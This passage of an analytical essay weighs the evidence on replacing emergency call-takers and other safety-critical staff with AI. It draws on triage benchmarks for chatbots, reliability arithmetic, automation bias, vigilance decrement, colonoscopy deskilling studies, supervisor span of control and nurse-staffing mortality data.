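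Small changes in wording can also change the result. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions without changing the meaning, many models did worse, although most coped well with simulated software faults. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming example from OpenAI's consumer health chatbot. In one of the written cases, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared for all 16 versions of the message that described only symptoms, but for none of the 16 that also included normal test results, even though those results did not make the patient any safer.

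An average score can hide very poor performance on unusual cases. Suppose 1% of calls are unusual, and an AI fails at half of these but at only one in 1,000 of the rest. The AI handles 99.4% of all calls correctly, but a service keeps experienced operators largely for the calls the AI gets wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues read the reasons chatbots gave when they underrated an emergency. The chatbots had often described a severe decline but chose a slower response because some familiar sign, such as active suicidal intent, was missing.

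A tired call-taker in one city may make a mistake that a colleague in another city would not, but a model used in both cities can make the same mistake in both on the same day. Agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs, a hazard that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They do not measure how often it happens. However, once someone finds the fault, the supplier may be able to correct it everywhere within days, far less time than it takes to retrain thousands of call-takers. Emergency centres are more likely to find such faults if they report errors to one another.

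### Twenty steps and 30,000 trials

Taking an emergency call involves many steps, such as finding the address, working out what happened, judging the urgency and choosing whom to send. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The AI would complete the whole task correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make one error in 2,000 steps.

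This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the AI or a person catches nine errors in ten as they happen, each step is effectively 99.9% reliable, and the success rate for the whole task rises to 98%. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, says that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

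Proving that failures are rare takes many trials. If an AI fails on average once in 10,000 calls, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent calls is 0.9999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n reaches about 30,000. A tester needs about 30,000 calls in a row without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. A single failure raises the required total to about 47,000. The New Orleans 911 agent handled roughly 39 events a day, by its supplier's count, and at that pace 30,000 would take more than two years.

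The model would also have to stay the same for those two years, because an update could introduce new failures. Somebody would have to mark every result correctly too, because an answer key that is wrong once in 100 cases can't support a claim about one failure in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular test of customer-service agents, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric cases for Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians rating the same case agreed on its urgency only 63% of the time.

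Safety-critical industries set even stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues quote a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Functional-safety standards cover equipment that must act to prevent an accident, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. For the strictest level, SIL 4, Rabanser and colleagues quote a chance of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, although the main standard allows up to one in 10,000 for equipment that acts only on demand. Showing by trials alone that a system meets the one-in-100,000 limit would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it meets the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

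Nobody tests aircraft equipment for long enough to show directly that it meets the aviation reliability target. Engineers add backups, so that several parts have to fail at once before anyone dies, and check each part against written requirements. Such checks are hard to do with a language model. But the target applies to equipment, and no airline could show that its pilots meet it. A regulator would have to decide whether an AI that replaces an operator counts as equipment or as crew. No current language model could come close to demonstrating the reliability required of equipment, whereas an AI that counted as crew would only have to do as well as the people it replaced.

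These targets cover only dangerous failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. Including benign errors, such as misspelt street names, would make an AI look worse than it is. It is fairer to count only catastrophic failures, but measuring them takes even more trials because they are rarer.

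### Reliability apart from accuracy

Most published tests report a model's average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 models to 2026's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 airline tasks and 165 others that involve browsing the web and handling files, and ran each task five times.

The consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails at a task therefore counts as perfectly consistent. A service can plan around that agent more easily than around one with an 80% chance of success on every run, which will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts but has only a 33% chance of succeeding in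 all five.

Rabanser and colleagues found that, across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the others. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. However, the newest models broke far fewer rules. This is decent evidence that greater ability does not automatically bring reliability. It is weak evidence about any particular operator's job, because refunding a plane ticket is not much like answering a 911 call, and the study tried only one software set-up for each set of tasks.

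To measure the reliability of AI agents, the non-profit METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In late 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the figures were about 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore handle much longer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50% success, but slightly shorter ones at 80%. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

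METR has since revised its figures, and newer models have longer horizons. The 2025 estimates were also rough, with a range for Claude's 50% horizon of under two hours to more than 20. They are a poor guide to safety-critical work, which needs a success rate far above 80%. If METR's curve for the Claude model held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR did not design the curve for this use, and the odd result is a good reason not to use it that way. Still, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how misleading it can be to judge a model by the tasks it completes half the time.

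### Recognising an emergency

Triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, is a large part of a call-taker's job. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on this task from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch, when it ran on a version of gpt-5-mini. They used 30 medical cases, each with and without objective findings such as test results, and varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances to get 960 answers. Each time, the chatbot had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department at once.

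In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. This 52% error rate drew a lot of attention, but it comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further set of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot chose the emergency department all 128 times. The 52% therefore doesn't apply to emergencies in general. The chatbot seems to miss some kinds very often and others hardly ever. An emergency centre could work around this by sending every asthma call to a person, but only if someone had tested the chatbot on asthma first.

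Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, which demanded a single letter and did not let the models ask questions, the models underrated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, they underrated 50%. That fell to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with one letter. Every free answer that underrated an emergency told the patient to see someone the same day, and often explained when to go straight to the emergency department. A doctor who checked a sample of the free answers thought most of them safe, and disagreed that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

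This is a convincing objection to the 52%, but it does not show that the models are reliable. If the answer format can change the result so much, an employer can also get the format wrong. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Software at an emergency centre needs a category to decide where a call goes next, so the answer format would matter there too.

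Two other tests used different emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of AI, had clinicians check them, and tried them on 15 chatbots, from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Xiao and colleagues' set of 150 questions included 50 high-risk questions about breathing.

| Systems | Emergencies | Answers | Not treated as an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
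| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 64 | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Four textbook emergencies | 128 | 0% |
| Six models, including GPT-5.4 | Asthma and ketoacidosis, original instructions | 48 | 17% |
| 15 chatbots, March 2026 | Psychiatric | 415 | 5.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.5, July 2026 | Breathing | 50 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, July 2026 | Breathing | 50 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1, July 2026 | Breathing | 50 | 22% |

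The rates are not comparable because the cases differed in difficulty. Some rates also rest on very few errors. For example, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated four of the 50 high-risk questions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. Real conversations could go better, since a chatbot can ask questions. They could also go much worse, since the psychiatric messages contained every relevant fact and were typically more than 550 words long, which no panicking caller would provide.

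Of the 786 wrong ratings that Weilnhammer and colleagues found, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of more of the other cases. A cautious AI passes many cases to people and saves little staff time, so an employer who wants savings has a reason to make it less cautious, as one of Doctronic's founders suggested doing in Utah.

### "The models are improving"

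Companies replace their models every few months, so these figures will be outdated as evidence against AI in 2028. This answers the slippery-slope argument only if newer models have fewer of the rare, dangerous failures, not just fewer average ones, before employers cut the operators who would catch them.

Progress on the failures that matter most has been mixed. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four model families. The newer model's emergency recognition rate was 7 percentage points higher in one family, 4 points higher in another, the same in the third, and 4 points lower in the fourth. Each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these differences amount to one or two cases and neither confirm nor rule out rapid improvement.

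Fast improvement can also lead employers to cut staff sooner. To get from one failure in 20 to one in 10,000, a system has to halve its failure rate about nine times. If it did so every six months, that would take four and a half years, and during the last two or three years a trial of a few hundred calls would often show no failures. An employer might cut staff during that period while the service still needed them. But if the improvement continued, the AI would eventually make fewer serious mistakes than the operators did. The fourth premise, that an AI working alone serves the public worse, would then probably be false for that task. A critic who accepts this can still object to the timing of the cuts, but no longer to the eventual replacement of the operators.

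### "People make mistakes too"

Trained staff do not always do better than chatbots. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses' and chatbots' triage ratings of about 1,500 children with physicians' ratings. Nurses agreed with the physician for 53% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%. Both models are now old, and agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of accuracy, but the result gives some reason to doubt that human triage is a gold standard.

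But this reply justifies replacing operators only if the comparison is fair. People and the AI have to face the same cases, and a missed heart attack has to count for more than an unnecessary ambulance. The tests of ChatGPT Health and the other chatbots did not give working call-takers the same cases. The comparison should also include an operator who uses the AI, since the European Cockpit Association's point about two pilots with new equipment applies equally to a call centre. It should also count unanswered calls, which favours the AI wherever staff are short.

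A shared model may not cause the same amount of harm as human operators, even if their error rates are equal. After a faulty update, the model could make most of its mistakes for the year in a single week, and hospitals in several cities would have to deal with them at once.

### "Several checks are safer than one"

An employer can use more than one model. If one AI misses 1% of emergencies and a second AI misses 1% of those the first missed, together they miss one in 10,000. Aviation engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts in the same way, and this is the most promising way to make an unreliable model fit for safety-critical work.

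The calculation depends on the errors being largely independent. Suppose instead that whatever misleads the first AI also misleads the second in a tenth of the emergencies the first one misses. The second AI still catches 99% of the rest. Together they now miss 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) of all emergencies, or about one in 900, roughly 11 times as many as before. Adding a third and a fourth AI with the same weakness could never bring the miss rate below one in 1,000.

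There is some evidence that models from different companies share weaknesses. In tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tended to underrate the asthma case without test results, as ChatGPT Health had done, though the doctor's doubts about the official answer make this an imperfect example. Reid and colleagues describe another way to lose independence, conformity bias, in which agents that can see one another's answers may reinforce an error instead of catching it. An employer could measure the overlap by giving both systems the same difficult cases separately and counting how many both get wrong. It could also add a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule that any caller who mentions trouble breathing goes to a person.

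A human reviewer is an independent check only if the reviewer's judgement does not start from the AI's answer. In Siddique's mathematical model of safety engineering, people and an AI find more hazards if they work separately and then compare results. If an engineer working alone finds 80% of hazards, the AI finds 60%, and the two are independent, together they find 1 − (0.2 × 0.4), or 92%. An engineer who reads the AI's list first tends to check what is on it and spend less time looking for what is missing. Siddique estimated the size of this effect in his model rather than measuring it.

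Siddique also expects that managers who see an AI finish a draft in minutes will press engineers to finish sooner, which leaves less time for independent work. Two separate assessments protect best against shared errors, but they save the least money because they take more staff time than a review of the AI's answer.

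## What a smaller crew can still catch

After a staffing cut, the remaining operators may still catch most of the AI's mistakes or very few. How many they catch depends on the size of the cut, but also on which cases they see, how well they understand those cases and how many need attention at once.

### The hardest part of the job

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they could not work out how to automate. In a chemical plant, the operator no longer makes routine adjustments but has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level. After years of only watching screens, the same operator may make it swing above and below the target, as a novice would, and may be unable to tell whether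 a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, added that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later recruits would have no chance to acquire the same skills. This makes the staffing question hard to settle with a trial, because a smaller crew tested today trained under the old arrangement and will probably do better than a similar crew in twenty years.

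Bainbridge's paper is a short argument with no experiment. Researchers have since tested some of its claims much more thoroughly than others.

### How many errors get through

Residual error means the AI errors that reach the public because nobody caught them. In its simplest form:

residual error = AI's error rate × (1 − share of output checked × chance that a check catches an error)

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI handles 10,000 calls and makes a dangerous error in 1% of them, or 100 calls, and that call-takers working without AI would make dangerous errors in 0.5% of calls.

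| Arrangement | Share of calls checked | Chance that a check catches an error | Errors that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, every call checked | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| AI, a quarter checked | 25% | 80% | 80 |
| AI, a quarter checked less well | 25% | 60% | 85 |
| AI alone | 0% | – | 100 |
| People without AI | – | – | 50 |

On these assumptions, the AI is safer than the old service if people check every call, but more dangerous if they check only a quarter. To match the old service, people would have to check about 63% of calls if they caught 80% of the errors in those calls, or 83% if they caught 60%. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed human error rate. If call-takers made dangerous errors in 1% of calls, even the worst arrangement in the table that includes some checking would be safer than the old service.

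When people check a quarter of the calls, the fall in detection from 80% to 60% lets through only five more errors out of every 100, because most errors were already going unchecked. If they checked every call, the same fall would double the errors that get through, from 20 to 40. Tired or trusting reviewers therefore do the most damage in a service that still checks every call and relies on those checks.

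Safety also doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the number of people. If two people independently check every call and each catches 80% of the errors, four of every 100 errors reach the public. With one person checking, 20 do. An employer could correctly point out that one person still catches 80 of the 96 errors the pair caught. A union could reply, also correctly, that five times as many errors now reach the public, which matters more to the callers.

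More checking is not always safer, because reviewers can add mistakes of their own, which the formula leaves out. If they wrongly overrule 1% of the AI's 9,900 acceptable answers, they create 99 new errors, although many of these may be harmless. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

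### Watching for something rare

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study in 1943 why British aircrews were missing German submarines on their radar screens. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer jump around a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare jumps that were twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and their performance declined little after that.

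Psychologists have since found this decline in many other tasks, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews more than 75 years of their work. The decline usually appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. This conclusion is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in the second hour. Laboratory signals are also faint and brief, whereas a reviewer can read a call transcript twice.

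Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that detection can fall for two reasons. A reviewer may become worse at telling a bad answer from a good one. Or she may see the difference as well as before but demand stronger evidence before she objects, perhaps because her last fifty doubts were unfounded. A break may help with the first problem but is less likely to help with the second, which depends more on what she expects to find and how her manager reacts to false alarms.

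People also tend to check automation less as it fails less often, according to earlier research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). A reviewer who reads 40 calls a day sees about 10,000 a year. She would see about two dangerous errors a week if the AI made them in 1% of calls, but only one a year if it made them in one call in 10,000.

Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, and sometimes more dangerous errors get through as a result. Suppose the AI's dangerous errors fall from 100 to 50 in 10,000 calls, but its reviewers relax and catch 50% of them instead of 80%. The errors that get through rise from 20 to 25. This can't happen if the improvement is large enough, because if the AI made only ten dangerous errors, no more than ten could get through even if the reviewers caught none.

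### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect even alert people who know the subject. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Half the doctors received the chatbot's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

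*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% when some of the advice was deliberately flawed. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of it came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by an average of 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

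The trial is good evidence that training alone does not protect people from bad advice. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the gap comes from doctors abandoning a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Some of it may come from the lack of good advice on three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy below that baseline.

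Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) discusses a study of 27 radiologists by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which the least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers fell from 82% to about 45%. A service that replaces veterans with cheaper reviewers therefore keeps the same number of checks but loses much of their value.

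Not every study finds doctors deferring to AI. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot was part of real consultations, and researchers looked for signs of its influence in the doctors' notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and the two groups ordered tests and planned treatment in similar ways. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. That seems too strong, because nobody planted errors to see whether doctors would repeat them. But these doctors also met the patient, so they had their own information to compare with the chatbot's. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of an emergency call has much less to compare it with.

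### Catching up with events

An operator who takes over has to know what has been happening as well as what to do. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, write that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. They base this figure on accidents, published research and discussions with experts, so it is a useful warning, not a measured average.

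Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the problem more directly in a 1995 experiment in which a computer helped people with a navigation task. When the computer failed, those who had left the decisions to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. People who had kept more of the decisions lost less understanding. The EASA simulator crews had a similar difficulty when a resting pilot returned.

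Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. Bainbridge gives the example of a control system that keeps correcting for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate. The operator then has to take over a serious problem without having seen it develop. She thought automatic systems should fail in obvious ways, which fluent language models rarely do.

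Some failures happen too fast for a person to respond. If a process can become dangerous within seconds, Bainbridge writes, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Adding another operator would not help. Unions would be wrong to count every post as a safeguard, because a person who needs ten minutes to respond can't stop a failure that takes one, and employers would also be wrong to rely on that person for protection.

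### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known study of skill decay and modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

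Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study was observational and other things changed too. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible.

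Two of the study's other results give some support to his doubt. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the earlier rate without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. A general cause, such as doctors hurrying, would lower both rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

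Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they have to work without it. If so, the doctors might recover quickly once they stopped using AI.

A newer trial in Norway found no decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

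| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first, so they kept little of what they had gained while the AI was on. For the experienced doctors, the result does not rule out a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, which would be similar to the Polish result. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which makes it harder to attribute their disagreement to rivalry between research groups.

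Together, the two studies are weak evidence that AI quickly erodes skill in people who still do the work. The doctors in both studies steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves throughout. A call-taker whose AI handles a whole category of calls gets no practice at those calls, and Bainbridge's argument is still more persuasive than the colonoscopy data for that situation.

### One supervisor, many machines

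An employer can also cut staff by raising the span of control, the number of AI systems, vehicles or cases that one person supervises at a time. Researchers on robot supervision, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, estimate the upper limit with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = time a system can run alone ÷ time each intervention takes + 1

If a driverless vehicle can run alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 vehicles. She helps one while the other ten drive, then moves on to the next. If each intervention takes 10 minutes, because she first has to work out what is happening, she can supervise only three.

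With 11 vehicles, the operator never rests, because 11 interventions of 2 minutes fill the 22-minute cycle. She could keep up only if the vehicles needed help one after another. If they needed it at random times, two or more would need her at once about 26% of the time. With six vehicles, this falls to about 10%. Queues would raise both figures somewhat.

Employers can reduce the problem by pooling supervisors. If ten people share 60 vehicles, each person still has six on average, but more than ten vehicles need help at once only about 2% of the time. A large control centre can therefore work safely with fewer people per vehicle than a small one, as long as requests for help are independent.

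In an emergency, many vehicles often need help at the same time. If a power cut stops all 60 vehicles together, the ten supervisors have six each, and the last vehicles wait 10 minutes before anyone starts to help them. Pooling the supervisors makes no difference, because none of them is idle. Waymo's remote assistants faced such a rush during the San Francisco blackout. An event like this may happen once a year and barely change the average time between interventions, so a staffing ratio based on averages doesn't account for it.

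Connections between AI agents add another common cause of failure. Reid and colleagues describe cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others and grows as they build on it. A person supervising several such agents may face a group of related failures and have to find the original mistake before any correction will hold.

A service could instead employ enough people to handle the worst hour it has to plan for. Most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day, which is expensive and makes it harder for them to stay attentive. Emergency centres and fire stations already accept some of this idle time, and training or other duties can fill part of it.

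### Alarms and selective review

Bainbridge proposed automatic alarms to compensate for the limits of attention, with further alarms to show when the first ones had failed, but too many alarms defeat the purpose. Johnsen and Park cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an accident in which operators faced a high workload and many alarms. They recommend designing alarms around operators' tasks but do not measure how much this would improve detection.

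Alarms work best when engineers can say in advance what counts as trouble, such as pressure above a limit. An AI's wrong advice about a burn doesn't cross any such limit, so software would have to estimate which answers are doubtful and send those to a person.

This could save a lot of work if it is done well. If the software flagged 90 of the 100 dangerous errors in the earlier example of 10,000 calls, along with 5% of the good answers, reviewers would receive 585 calls, about 6% of the total. If they caught 80% of the errors among those calls, 28 errors would reach the public, compared with 20 when people check everything. About one flagged call in seven would contain a dangerous error, which should also help reviewers stay attentive. This is the best argument that a much smaller crew could be nearly as safe.

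The saving disappears if the software is bad at choosing which calls to flag. If it flagged only 30 of the 100 errors, 76 would get through. The psychiatric triage tests showed that an AI's own confidence is a poor guide, so the choice may have to be based on something else.

The quality of the signal can matter even when two systems are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. An employer who chose by accuracy alone could need a third more review than necessary. A 76% target is far too low for safety-critical work, and the share of cases to review would presumably rise steeply as the target approached 100%.

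A randomised trial offers more direct evidence that warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some were also shown the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each piece of advice, based on ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

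That is encouraging, but the true benefit could be small, and the trial does not show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure produced it. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may spot such errors more easily than ones a model makes naturally. If all the models share a blind spot, the light will be green for the errors they miss, and the reviewer will get no warning.

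### Practice and planted errors

To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Some operators may welcome the chance, since she knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual. She also warned that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training, so an employer who cuts the number of operators may not be able to cut training as well.

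This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for any particular amount of practice. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI in the second period and still found fewer adenomas. If the AI caused this decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Routine practice also does little to prepare anyone for a rare emergency. A simulator can help, but only with faults that somebody has thought to include.

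Employers can also plant test errors among the AI's real answers to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airport security inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Reviewers who expect errors may look harder. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, gives some idea of how long this effect might last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between.

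These numbers are small and the failures were not planted tests for trained reviewers, so the effect might last longer in a control room. If the effect does fade after a single good answer, an employer would have to plant errors so often that reviewers would spend much of their time on fakes. Bainbridge also warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Telling reviewers about each planted error as soon as they have dealt with it might limit this distrust, since they could then tell the planted errors from the system's own.

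Planting errors may be a better way to measure how well reviewers check than asking them, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident after missing a defect. If an employer plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 40, the true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66% and 90%. Repeating the test after each staff cut would reveal a large fall in detection before it appeared in the accident record. The employer would still have to plant errors that resemble the AI's real ones, including those its reviewers have so far missed.

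## What fewer staff do to the quality of service

Reviewers who miss planted errors will probably miss real ones, but a missed error does not always hurt anyone. The fourth premise is that an AI serves the public worse when too few people, or none, work beside it. Testing that premise means counting deaths, missed cancers and callers left waiting.

Researchers have made three kinds of comparison that seem relevant. Some studies compare services with more and fewer staff, without any AI. Others add AI and keep all the staff. Only the third kind, in which a service uses AI to reduce what its staff do, tests the premise directly.

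A hypothetical case in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to confuse how well a person and an AI work together with how well the AI works alone. A researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory gets help from an AI that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%. Radpour concludes that even an imperfect AI can make a laboratory safer, which is right as long as the person stays. But if the laboratory took the rise from 80% to 94% as proof that the AI works and let it work alone, the share of hazards spotted would fall to 70%, lower than when the researcher worked without help.

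### More patients per nurse

Hospitals have some of the best data on how having fewer staff affects service when AI isn't involved. Ward nurses are a reasonable comparison for operators because much of their job is noticing when a patient is getting worse.

*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) linked the records of 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals with a survey of 26,516 of their nurses. About 1.3% of the patients died in hospital within 30 days of admission. The odds of dying were 7% higher (95% confidence interval 3% to 11%) for each additional patient per nurse, which at that death rate is about nine more deaths per 10,000 patients.

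The effect appears only after substantial statistical adjustment. When Aiken and colleagues adjusted only for differences between countries, staffing seemed to have no effect (odds ratio 1.005). The link emerged once they also adjusted for how ill the patients were, the kind of hospital and how many of its nurses had degrees. The adjusted result may well be right, since hospitals that take the sickest patients tend to employ more nurses, which would hide the benefit in the raw figures. But it depends on having adjusted for the right things. If well-run hospitals have more nurses and also better surgeons, the estimated benefit of more nurses will include some of the benefit of better surgeons.

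Later researchers have raised similar concerns. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023) warn in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England* that studies of a single professional group may overestimate its effect or overlook what other staff contribute. Haegdorens, Van Bogaert and colleagues (2019) criticize existing studies in *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality* for either averaging over whole hospitals or adjusting poorly for other causes.

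The European study also suggests that the qualifications of the nurses who remain after a cut matter. Patients' odds of death were 7% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses with a degree. Aiken and colleagues calculate that a hospital with six patients per nurse and 60% graduates would have almost 30% lower mortality than one with eight patients per nurse and 30% graduates. By their figures, the lighter workload accounts for a reduction of about 12% and the higher share of graduates for about 20%. An employer who kept every post but hired less qualified people might therefore do as much damage as one who cut posts.

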